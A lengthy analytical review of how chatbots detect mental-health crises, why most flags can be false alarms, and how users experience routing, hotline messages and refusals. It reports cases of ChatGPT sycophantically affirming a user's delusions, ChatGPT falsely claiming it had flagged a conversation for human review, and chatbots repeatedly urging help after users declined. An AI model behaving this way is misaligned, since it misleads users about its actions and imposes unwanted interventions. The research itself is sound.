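Critics of ChatGPT and Claude disagree about whether users should be able to see safety interventions. ChatGPT's users were angry that the switch was hidden, whereas Fitzgerald thinks safety instructions should never be visible to users. The disabled woman whom Tang and colleagues interviewed preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle change of subject, because she at least knew that something she had said had triggered the system. Hiding the mechanism would spare users an insult but leave them unable to challenge a mistake. A short notice that a safety rule had changed the reply,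 with no speculation about the user's mental health, might satisfy most of these people.

### What the Keep4o protests were about

The largest collections of complaints come from Keep4o, a campaign to save GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users found the warmest model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 when GPT-5 arrived, restored it within days after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests were mainly about losing a model for good, so they are indirect evidence about how being flagged affects users.

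Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, published between 6 and 14 August 2025, seven weeks before the routing dispute. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, with some posts doing both. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to appeal to users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This pattern fits the critics' view that taking away a person's choice is a grievance separate from missing a favourite model.

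A later and larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), covers the months when routing was in use. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, of which 57,419 were clear enough to classify. Only 7.9% of these were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions in the model's behaviour. Among the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 20.9% opposed such interventions, and 12.9% objected to the stigmatising of GPT-4o's users, for example as addicted or delusional.

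So routing was a grievance within the movement but not its main subject. The percentages are provisional, because an AI model sorted the posts and Wu has not yet validated its labels for themes or demands. They also count posts rather than people, and the average account wrote almost ten posts.

Defenders of the newer models can point to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, in which Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether the models had become colder. They ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score the 2,100 replies. Average empathy was almost identical, between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never fell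 below 7.8.

That is a serious point in favour of the newer models, though they were worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals. But each conversation in the test used only one model, so Keeman and Keeman did not test the mid-conversation switch that a user might object to. Changing from one model to another can be jarring even if the two are equally empathetic on average.

### Abrupt refusals and repeated referrals

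Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological harm that can arise when safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. They reason from psychotherapy, where ending treatment without preparation counts as abandonment and can reawaken a patient's earlier experiences of rejection. They concede that a chatbot is not a therapist, but argue that a person who has confided in one may feel something similar and become less willing to seek help again.

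Ni and Yang offer a concept and a set of hypotheses, but no measurements. Their one illustration is an anonymous post from the social network RedNote, in which a safety warning about trauma and the risk of self-harm interrupted a conversation that the user had found deeply empathetic. If that user was at risk, the warning was not a false alarm. The harm they describe could affect anyone whose conversation is cut off, and people in real danger may be the most vulnerable to it.

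Ni and Yang propose a gradual transition as a remedy, though nobody has yet shown that it works. The chatbot would explain its safety rules before a crisis arises, acknowledge the user's feelings when a rule applies, describe the limit as the chatbot's own, and offer at least two ways to continue. Much of this would also suit wrongly flagged users, who could learn what had happened and choose to carry on.

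Another complaint is that the chatbot keeps showing hotline messages to users who don't want them. *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes messages that appeared when the writer was talking about their own life and not asking for help. Each message made the writer angrier. The writer asks OpenAI for a way to disable the messages and report mistakes.

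In a September 2026 audit, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each conversation began with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

Every chatbot recommended help at the start, but they differed widely in how long they persisted. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after a single refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. In 53.6% of all conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the subject changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies about castles, medieval food and similar topics. Of the 8,818 replies that urged a reluctant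 user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them.

A chatbot may be right to keep suggesting help to someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, and Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify giving up after one refusal. A wrongly flagged novelist would experience the same persistence as nagging. The researchers' audit doesn't show this, because every simulated user had expressed suicidal thoughts and none said that the chatbot had misunderstood. It also tested the underlying models without the instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. Still, asking what stands in the way of getting help would serve both kinds of user. A person in danger might mention money or fear of the police, and the novelist could explain that the suicidal character was fictional.

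### When annoyance becomes injury

People who post complaints, sign petitions or volunteer for interviews are probably more upset than the average flagged user. But someone who never notices a silent switch of model won't complain about it, even if the replies were worse. The volume of protest therefore can't show how common false alarms are. Nobody outside the companies knows how many users they have wrongly flagged, and the companies may not know either, since they can count flags but usually can't check who was in danger.

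Defenders of wide detection can accept all these accounts and still argue that brief annoyance is not injury. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed partly supports them. He felt angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, as if he were losing a friend, but later decided that the response had been right. However, he did need help. A wrongly flagged user's anger may also fade, but that user has no such benefit to recognize later.

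The reply works well for an occasional banner, because the user can close it, the chatbot keeps answering, and nobody else finds out. It works less well for the forum writer, who kept seeing hotline messages while recounting painful experiences and had no way to tell the system it was wrong.

It also covers a single switch of model, if the replacement answers competently. Lex lost very little when a different model wrote a summary. The loss is larger for somebody whose work depends on a consistent voice, such as a novelist halfway through a chapter, and it grows with every message the system reroutes. Turley's assurance that each switch is temporary does not help much if emotional writing triggers another a minute later.

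When a chatbot wrongly suggests that someone is mentally ill, that person may go on wondering whether it was right, especially if they have been ill before or trust the chatbot's judgement. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of personal accounts, and no published study seems to have followed wrongly flagged users to see how long the doubt lasts.

Supporters of detection also have reason to worry about false alarms, because a user who stops confiding in a chatbot after one, or learns which words to avoid, will be harder to detect in a real crisis. Vale's substitutions show that a user can adapt this way. How many do is unknown, but even a small number would mean that some false alarms cause missed crises later.

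A mistaken note in one of OpenAI's safety summaries could make the chatbot's later replies worse, even if the user doesn't know the note exists and so isn't annoyed by it. OpenAI's test on ordinary chats suggests that the summaries do most users little harm, but the average result could easily look fine even if the few users with mistaken notes got worse replies.

The reply fails altogether for alerts sent to a parent or friend, because the user can't close or retract them, and the person who receives one may be frightened, angry or intrusive. Adults choose their own trusted contact in ChatGPT, which removes part of the objection. But someone who agreed to an alert in a real emergency may still have to persuade a worried friend that the alert was a mistake.

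## The case that better detectors can remove most of the conflict

A better detector can reduce both missed crises and false alarms, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. If the detector reliably scores people in danger higher than tired students and novelists, a company can catch as many crises as before while flagging far fewer people who are well. People who take this view attribute most false alarms to crude detectors that react to words without accounting for context.

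Any trained clinician would distinguish someone describing a past suicide attempt from someone who intends to die now. In *MindGuard*, which announces a family of detectors for mental health conversations, Sword Health argues that general-purpose safety classifiers treat all mentions of self-harm alike, so that "I feel like I'm drowning" can trigger a needless intervention. They can also miss danger expressed in unexpected words, such as "She pushes me, so I push her back", which may point to the abuse of an elderly person. This diagnosis favors Sword Health's own product, but other people can test it.

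### How the proposals work

Before training a classifier, developers can have clinicians define what counts as a crisis. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Sword Health's announcement, describes three categories written with psychologists: self-harm, harm to others, and safe. The safe category includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma without current risk, and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work". A past suicide attempt counts as a risk only if the person links it to current suicidal thoughts. Training on these categories gives a classifier many examples of painful talk that needs no intervention.

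Experts draw these lines in different places, however. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines six types of crisis plus "no crisis", developed with practitioners and academics who had experienced mental illness themselves. One type is an anxiety crisis, and its examples include "I had a panic attack in the middle of class", which describes something already over. MindGuard's categories, by contrast, treat anxiety without suicidal thoughts as safe. Another of the six types, violent thoughts, includes people who are frightened by their own unwanted urges, which can be a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder. A company could therefore lower its reported rate of false alarms just by choosing different categories.

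The next step is to label messages using the whole conversation. To train MindGuard, Farinhas and colleagues had one language model play a patient and another a therapist in about 300 scenarios. The model that had played the patient then read each finished conversation five times and labelled every patient message by majority vote. Later messages can clarify an ambiguous one, so these labels should be more accurate than labels based on single sentences. The finished detector sees only the conversation so far, as it would in live use. SonderMind (2026), a mental health company, has released 200 test conversations that include both people in crisis and people working through past trauma.

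A detector can also carry context from one turn to the next and check suspicious messages twice. Areias and colleagues tested the effect of adding their pass-gate, the slower reasoning model, to the lightweight classifier. On a public NVIDIA dataset, the pass-gate cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1.6%, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On Reddit posts about mental health, the false positive rate fell much less, from 7.5% to 5.9%. Each test item was a single prompt or post, so the improvement came from the second check and not from earlier turns.

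A company can set separate thresholds for separate interventions. SonderMind distinguishes between doing nothing, showing resources while the conversation continues, and a "static block" for high-risk situations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Slingshot's chatbot Ash, only the classifier controls the helpline banner, so a user who mentions an old suicide attempt may see helpline details while Ash keeps talking normally. This makes many false alarms less disruptive without making the classifier more accurate.

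### A filter tested on 1,800 messages

Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a detector built by the health technology company Verily. They used language models to write 900 crisis messages and 900 harmless ones. The crises covered eight types, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse, plus a set of mixed cases. Two clinicians independently labelled every message and agreed almost perfectly. The detector first screens messages for any crisis, then sorts the flagged ones by type. The first step wrongly flagged seven of the harmless messages and missed nine of the crises.

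For suicide, the sorting step produced 17 false positives and four misses, with a specificity of 0.978 and a positive predictive value of 0.875. The filter sorted only the 898 messages it had already flagged, and 891 of those were real crises, so at least ten of the 17 false positives were other crises mislabelled as suicide. The positive predictive value therefore mainly measures how well the filter distinguishes suicide from other emergencies.

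The positive predictive value would also fall sharply in ordinary traffic. About 14% of the 898 messages concerned suicide. If only 0.15% did, the share OpenAI estimates among its weekly users, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 6%, because false alarms on harmless messages would far outnumber correct detections. This is a rough illustration, since screening would remove most ordinary messages before sorting began.

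Nelson and colleagues did a similar calculation for the screening step. If 0.5% of messages were crises, 38.3% of flags would be correct at the error rates measured on Verily's messages, but only 3.4% at those measured on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from the NVIDIA dataset.

The gap is so large because the harmless messages in Verily's set were about things like appointments, insurance bills and laboratory results, while 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. A detector can easily tell "I want to kill myself" from a request to move a blood test. The harmless messages in the NVIDIA set were much closer to the subject of suicide, and the filter wrongly flagged 56 of 397. Most people's messages to a general chatbot probably resemble Verily's set, but someone who writes about death every day may face an error rate closer to the one on the NVIDIA set.

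A classifier from the research institute Mila and the online safety group ROOST shows a similar gap between easy and hard material. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier was nearly perfect on 1,200 synthetic examples, but its recall was about 0.89 on a smaller set of indirect and coded cases.

The results for Verily's filter also only partly support the idea that specialised detectors raise fewer false alarms. On the NVIDIA messages, Verily's filter wrongly flagged 56, compared with 40 for OpenAI's general moderation tool and 45 for NVIDIA's own tool, though the differences in specificity were not statistically significant. Verily's filter was much better at finding crises. It missed seven, while OpenAI's tool missed 47 and NVIDIA's missed 37. A stricter setting might raise fewer false alarms in exchange for missing more crises, but Nelson and colleagues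 did not test one. They conclude that where crises are rare, even the best models would raise too many false alarms to operate without human review.

### MindGuard against general-purpose classifiers

MindGuard provides more direct evidence that a specialised detector can reduce false alarms. Ten psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot therapist, and three others labelled each patient message as safe or unsafe, using only that message and the conversation before it. The test set contains 67 conversations and 1,134 patient messages, of which 3.7% were unsafe.

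Farinhas and colleagues compared the detectors with each one's threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, so none could look better by missing more people. The competing detectors were Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Detector | Size | Safe messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MindGuard | 8 | 3.1% |
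| MindGuard | 4 | 4.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 120 | 8.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 71.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 82.2% |

Farinhas and colleagues report that MindGuard reduces false alarms by a factor of 2 to 26. The 26 is relative to the worst competing detector. Compared with the best one, the larger MindGuard model roughly halved the false alarms, from about 72 messages to about 34. The improvement is substantial, but at a false alarm rate of 3.1%, someone who sent 100 harmless messages of this kind would still be wrongly flagged about three times.

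The test also favoured MindGuard somewhat. Sword Health built the detector and helped define the categories used to judge which answers were right, although Farinhas and colleagues gave the rival detectors those categories with examples. Only about 42 messages were unsafe, so reclassifying a few of them could noticeably change the results. Sword Health has released the models and the test data, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

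MindGuard also reduced missed crises. In simulated conversations that gradually built up to a crisis, one chatbot without a detector failed to intervene in 25.1% of cases. Adding the smaller MindGuard model cut this to 7.6%, a 70% reduction, compared with a 44% reduction from the larger OpenAI classifier. These results support the claim that better detection can help people in danger and people who are well at the same time.

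Training a model on mental health material does not guarantee such gains. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six general chatbots with six specialised models and found that mental health chatbots such as SoulChat2 and Simpsybot were consistently worse at identifying crises than general models such as GPT-4o-mini. These were chatbots rather than purpose-built detectors, but the results show that training a model to talk like a therapist does not necessarily teach it to assess risk.

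### What happened in real conversations

The audit of Ash is a rare test on real users. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any detector's decisions, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The AI judge used for the audit had flagged all six and five others. Its specificity was 99.2%, yet only six of its 11 flags were correct. With so few cases, the true share of correct flags could be much higher or lower.

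The same audit offers some of the best evidence that a simple technical change can remove many false alarms. The judge evaluated each conversation four times. In September 2025, one vote was enough to flag a conversation, and the judge flagged 576 of 10,000. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could sustainably review, so in December Stamatis and colleagues required three votes. The stricter rule would have removed 318 of the September flags, or 55%. Among those 318, the audit found no user who was at risk and had gone without crisis resources. These flags only sent conversations to reviewers, though, and a company might be less willing to require more votes before showing users a banner.

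### What context clears and what it carries over

In May 2026, OpenAI reported that better use of context had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI says its goal is to connect warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations". But it measured these gains only on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, so they don't show whether false alarms fell. A model that simply treated more users as being at risk, whether or not they were, could have improved just as much. OpenAI's separate check on ordinary chats measured the quality of replies and which ones users preferred, not how many harmless users ChatGPT treated as being at risk.

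Context can keep a detector from flagging a doctoral student who types "I can't do this any more" after three hours of footnotes, but it can also make the detector more likely to flag someone who once disclosed a crisis. Suppose people at risk are 20 times as likely as everyone else to ask how many tablets come in a packet. The question would raise a user's estimated risk from 0.1% to about 2%, but if an earlier disclosure had already raised the estimate to 2%, the same question would raise it to about 29%.

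With the 4.8% threshold for contacting a relative, the company would send an alert about the second user but not the first. If these invented figures were accurate, 71% of the alerts about people like the second user would still be needless. This would not be a flaw in the detector, because people who have disclosed suicidal thoughts are at higher risk on average. Even with better detection, people who have recovered would therefore face more false alarms than others, unless the company limited how long a disclosure counts.

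Some designs include such a limit. After a confirmed flag, Ash is monitored more closely for at most five turns or until the session ends. The pass-gate that Areias and colleagues built does not treat a past disclosure alone as enough to confirm or rule out risk. Both rules seem sensible, but neither the Sword Health tests nor the Ash audit followed people whose crisis had passed to see how often old disclosures led to new false alarms.

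### Clinicians can still choose caution

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, show that expert rules may not reduce false alarms. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology finalised four rules for chatbot replies, such as requiring a crisis resource whenever the user is in crisis. In their system, a language model answers factual questions about the exchange, and a program applies the rules to those answers. The system raised 39 false alarms on 81 replies that were acceptable under the crisis rule, according to the clinicians' labels. The same language model raised 23 when it judged the replies directly from the written rules. Each approach missed two of the 13 real violations.

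These results come from a revised version of the rules, which narrowed the definition of acute distress, among other changes. On the messages the clinicians had labelled, the revision raised specificity for crisis signals from 27.6% to 60.5% but lowered sensitivity from 94.4% to 83.3%. The system also blocked more replies to 500 borderline health prompts that most of a panel of safety models had judged harmless, with the share rising from 6% to 16%. The new wording left the language model unable to give a usable answer about acute distress in 56 cases, and the system treats missing information as a sign of danger.

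Lyu and colleagues calculated that ignoring missing information would have cut the blocked replies to 24 of the 500, or about 5%. Longer conversations might supply some of the missing facts, since this test used single exchanges. Still, better technology made the trade-off visible but did not settle it. When the clinicians were shown the false alarms from the cautious setting, they kept it because they considered the extra caution worth them.

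### A better average can leave some people behind

A reduction in false alarms may not help the people who are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose a service has 10,000 users who are not at risk, including 500 who write intensely about dark subjects. A detector wrongly flags 14% of the intense writers (70 people) and 2% of the other 9,500 (190 people). A new version halves the rate for the larger group but leaves the rate for intense writers unchanged. Total false alarms fall from 260 to 165, and the company can truthfully announce a reduction of more than a third. But the same 70 intense writers are still wrongly flagged, and their share of all false alarms has risen from 27% to 42%.

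Better detectors could easily help some users and not others, because developers improve performance on the kinds of cases in their test sets. The safe examples that Farinhas and colleagues describe are mostly things people say in therapy, such as accounts of trauma and metaphors about death. Training on these examples may do little to reduce false alarms for a novelist whose character is writing a suicide note. Adding fiction, role-play and unusual interests to the training data could help, and nothing in the design of these detectors prevents it.

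Developers would also have to report results for each group. Areias and colleagues used simulated patients with assigned personalities, including "storytellers" and "catastrophizers", whose ordinary messages a detector might misread. They published results by type of risk and length of conversation but not by personality, and with only nine catastrophizers among the 200 patients, a separate figure for them would have been very uncertain. They also assessed the chatbot's safety responses only in conversations where clinicians had found real risk, so they did not measure how needless crisis responses affected the other conversations.

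## Why most flags can be wrong and heavy users receive more of them

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags, because so few of the people it screens are in danger. The best public figures on how few come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Together these groups make up at most 0.37% of users, since some users belong to more than one.

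OpenAI warned that the estimates could "change materially" as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have published newer ones. They also count what people write rather than how many people are in danger. Platformer compared them with a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. The two are not directly comparable, because the 12.6% covers a whole year and one age group, and thinking about suicide is more common than planning it. But the 12.6% is 84 times OpenAI's figure, and part of the gap is probably people who never mention such thoughts to ChatGPT.

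The estimates could also be too high, since OpenAI needs some kind of detector to produce them, and a detector can flag users by mistake. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the users who show explicit signs, wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, and flags 0.15% of users in total. Only about 0.056% of users would show the signs, and two-thirds of the flagged users would be false positives. OpenAI's post mentions false positives but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

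### One million users

If the base rate is 0.15%, 1,500 of one million users are at risk and 998,500 are not. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of the users at risk. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,985 users who are not at risk, so only 11.9% of its 11,335 flags are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% leaves about 999 false alarms and raises the share of correct flags to 57%.

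The general formula, with b for the base rate, s for the sensitivity and r for the false positive rate, is

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + r × (1 − b))

The table applies it to three base rates, keeping the sensitivity at 90%. The lowest rate is OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, and the highest is roughly the rate clinicians found in conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash.

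| Base rate | Flags correct at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 5.9% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.15% | 11.9% | 57% | 93% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

At a base rate of 0.15%, most flags are correct only if the false positive rate is below about 0.135%, or one mistake for every 740 users who are well. Even on Verily's easy test messages, its filter had a false positive rate of 0.8%, nearly six times that limit.

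The 90% sensitivity is also an assumption, and the disputed tests of ChatGPT's alerts to parents suggest that some systems may catch far fewer people. If the false positive rate stays the same, lower sensitivity makes each flag less likely to be correct. With a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 1%, only 7% of flags would be correct.

### How exposure adds up over a year

The calculation so far counts each user once, but many detectors judge conversations, and some people have far more conversations than others. Let f be the chance that the detector wrongly flags a harmless conversation. It leaves that conversation alone with probability 1 − f. If its mistakes are independent of one another, a person who has n harmless conversations gets through all of them without a false alarm with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

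1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose f is 0.1%. Somebody who has five conversations a week has 260 in a year and a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Somebody who has fifty a week has 2,600 in a year and a 93% chance. The detector treats every conversation alike, so this difference would exist even if it had no bias against anybody's way of writing. (Whether detectors also make more mistakes about some groups than others at equal use is a separate question.)

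The expected number of false alarms rises tenfold between these two people, from 0.26 a year to 2.6, but the chance of at least one only quadruples because it can't exceed 100%. To bring the heavy user's yearly chance back down to 23%, the company would have to cut f to 0.01%. If the detector judges each message separately, someone who has one very long conversation can be as exposed as someone who has many short ones.

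Heavy use also makes each flag less informative. In a week, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of people who have five harmless conversations and 4.9% of people who have fifty. If 0.15% of both groups are at risk and the detector catches 90% of them, 21% of the flagged light users are at risk, but only 2.7% of the flagged heavy users are. More conversations also give the detector more chances to catch a heavy user in a real crisis, but even if it caught every one, the 2.7% would rise only to 3%.

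Flags on heavy users would be as reliable as flags on light users if about 1.45% of heavy users were at risk, nearly ten times the base rate assumed here. A company that wants to justify the extra false alarms on the grounds that heavy users are in more danger needs evidence of a difference about that large.

### When the same people are flagged repeatedly

A person's style, subjects and jokes recur from one conversation to the next, so the detector's mistakes about that person probably recur too. The opposite extreme from independent mistakes would be a detector that wrongly flags a tenth of the conversations of 1% of users, because of how they write, and never wrongly flags anyone else. Across all conversations, f would still be 0.1%.

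If everyone has five conversations a week, the detector now wrongly flags about 1% of users in a year instead of 23%, but each of them receives about 26 false alarms. At fifty conversations a week, it still wrongly flags 1% of users, and each receives about 260 false alarms a year, or five a week. A company would see a great improvement over the independent case if it counted wrongly flagged users, but none if it counted false alarms.

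Real services presumably lie between the two extremes. Counts of how many users received one, two or twenty flags in a year would show roughly where, but no company seems to have published them.

Besides style, an incorrect note in one of OpenAI's safety summaries could connect mistakes by making several later conversations look more alarming than they are.

Consistent misreading can also make a detector miss danger. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had invented a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, Ash's safety classifier didn't react, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

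### What happened in 20,000 conversations with Ash

The audit of Ash tests some of this arithmetic on real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. If the AI judge flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed 97% of the time. The table compares the two months, before and after the team raised the number of the judge's four votes needed for a flag.

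| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 (5.8%) | 224 (2.2%) |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 (16%) | 35 (51%) |

The team adopted the stricter rule because its clinicians couldn't keep up with the false flags, and under it the share of reviewed conversations that had been correctly flagged tripled. These shares probably understate the judge's accuracy, because they exclude conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier, which were presumably more likely to involve real distress.

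The blinded review of 600 random conversations gives a fairer estimate. Six of its 11 flags were correct, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 83%. If only 0.15% of the conversations had contained real signs, instead of 1%, about 15% of flags would have been correct at the same error rates. That figure is a rough guide to a general chatbot, because most conversations there are about things like recipes and code, which should be easier to clear.

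The judge also tended to flag the same conversations repeatedly, rather than at random. In September, 231 conversations received exactly one vote out of four and 87 received exactly two. If the votes had been random, a rate high enough to produce 231 single votes would have produced only about two double votes. Some of these conversations contained real risk, which explains part of the pattern. But in December the clinicians also rejected 33 conversations that the judge had flagged at least three times out of four.

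Requiring more votes removes the judge's random mistakes but not its consistent ones, so it would do little for a novelist whose chapters always look alarming. However, the audit shows this only for repeated readings of the same conversation, because Stamatis and colleagues do not report how flags were distributed among users.

Limited human review affects larger services too. In the example with a million users and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector produces 11,335 flags a week. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, that is 945 hours of work, or about 24 full-time jobs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five people could review all the flags. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. False alarms in such a queue delay help for the people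 who need it.

### Whether heavy use is a sign of danger

There are decent reasons to suspect that heavy users are at higher risk than others. Unhealthy attachment involves heavy use almost by definition. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and somebody who neglects those things for a chatbot is likely to spend a lot of time with it.

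Long conversations might also create danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long interactions. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced the research behind OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). An article on the MIT Media Lab's website calls the findings about heavy users "troubling". OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break from this research. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months until reports of severe harm revived it.

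ChatGPT now shows reminders to take a break during long sessions. These depend only on session length, so they reach every heavy user, whether or not that person is at risk. But unlike Claude's long conversation reminder, they don't require the chatbot to look for signs of mental illness.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the worst cases. It covers 19 people whose long exchanges with chatbots had drawn them into delusions, such as the belief that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. The participants or their families had reported psychological harm, and one participant had died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person.

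These people were heavy users, but their median conversation had only 14 messages. A detector that looked only for very long conversations would have missed at least half of theirs.

Moore and colleagues also found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. They leave open whether such messages prolong a conversation or appear because someone is already absorbed in it.

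The researchers had a language model score each message against 28 descriptions, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts", then checked every message it marked as suicidal or violent. The model was wrong about 12 of the 81 messages it marked as suicidal (15%) and 51 of the 133 it marked as violent (38%), even though the researchers had set a high threshold for both and everyone in the sample had a history of harm.

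Separating role-play from sincere statements remained difficult through many rounds of revision. The same errors would probably make up a larger share of the flags among ordinary users, who write far more fiction than threats. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review, and do not offer it as a way to tell delusional conversations from others. They want future work to help distinguish people who need clinical care from those whose use of technology is "adaptive—if unconventional".

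### A million words from one user

Allan Brooks's case shows how much text one crisis can produce. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. They run to more than a million words, longer than all seven Harry Potter novels combined.

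Adler ran part of the transcripts through classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed and released. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Futurism reports that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

These classifiers grade the chatbot's replies rather than estimate whether the user is ill, which might allow a gentler intervention. A company could correct a chatbot that agrees with everything without having to decide that any user is delusional, and a false alarm would do little more than make the chatbot flatter the user less.

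But Adler's figures come from a single case already known to have gone wrong. Platformer notes that ChatGPT had become excessively agreeable in April 2025, the month before Brooks's crisis. If the classifiers had also found unwavering agreement in 80% of its replies to people who were well, the 85% would show a problem with the chatbot but would hardly help identify users in danger.

The transcripts also suggest that asking users is an unreliable way to count false alarms. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT told him that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't request a review or see whether an automatic flag exists. Brooks, who was left worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder, according to Fortune (2025), couldn't reliably learn from the chatbot whether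 a detector had flagged him, and neither can a well person who is wrongly flagged.

### Why cases of harm can't give the risk

Reporters have found the same pattern on a larger scale. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The Times describes people who came back every day for many hours.

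All this research studies past chatbot use among people who came to harm, so it can show that heavy use is common among harmed users. But a company deciding whom to flag needs to know how common harm is among heavy users, which depends on how many heavy users there are.

Suppose that 200 of a million users come to harm and that 180 of them are heavy users. If the service has 50,000 heavy users, 0.36% of them come to harm, which is 171 times the rate among light users. If it has 400,000, 0.045% do, about 14 times the rate among light users. The 200 case histories would be identical either way. Even with only 50,000 heavy users, more than 99.6% of them come to no harm, so flagging people for heavy use alone would be wrong nearly every time.

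The Stanford-led sample has the same limit. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. That makes sense for a study of how delusional spirals unfold, but it means the sample can't include someone who sends a chatbot 20,000 messages, writes three novels with it and comes to no harm.

A crisis may also cause heavy use rather than result from it. Brooks wrote at such length partly because he thought he was saving the world. If that is typical, a sudden jump above a person's usual level might be a better warning sign than a high total, and using it would spare people who have always written all day from false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested this publicly.

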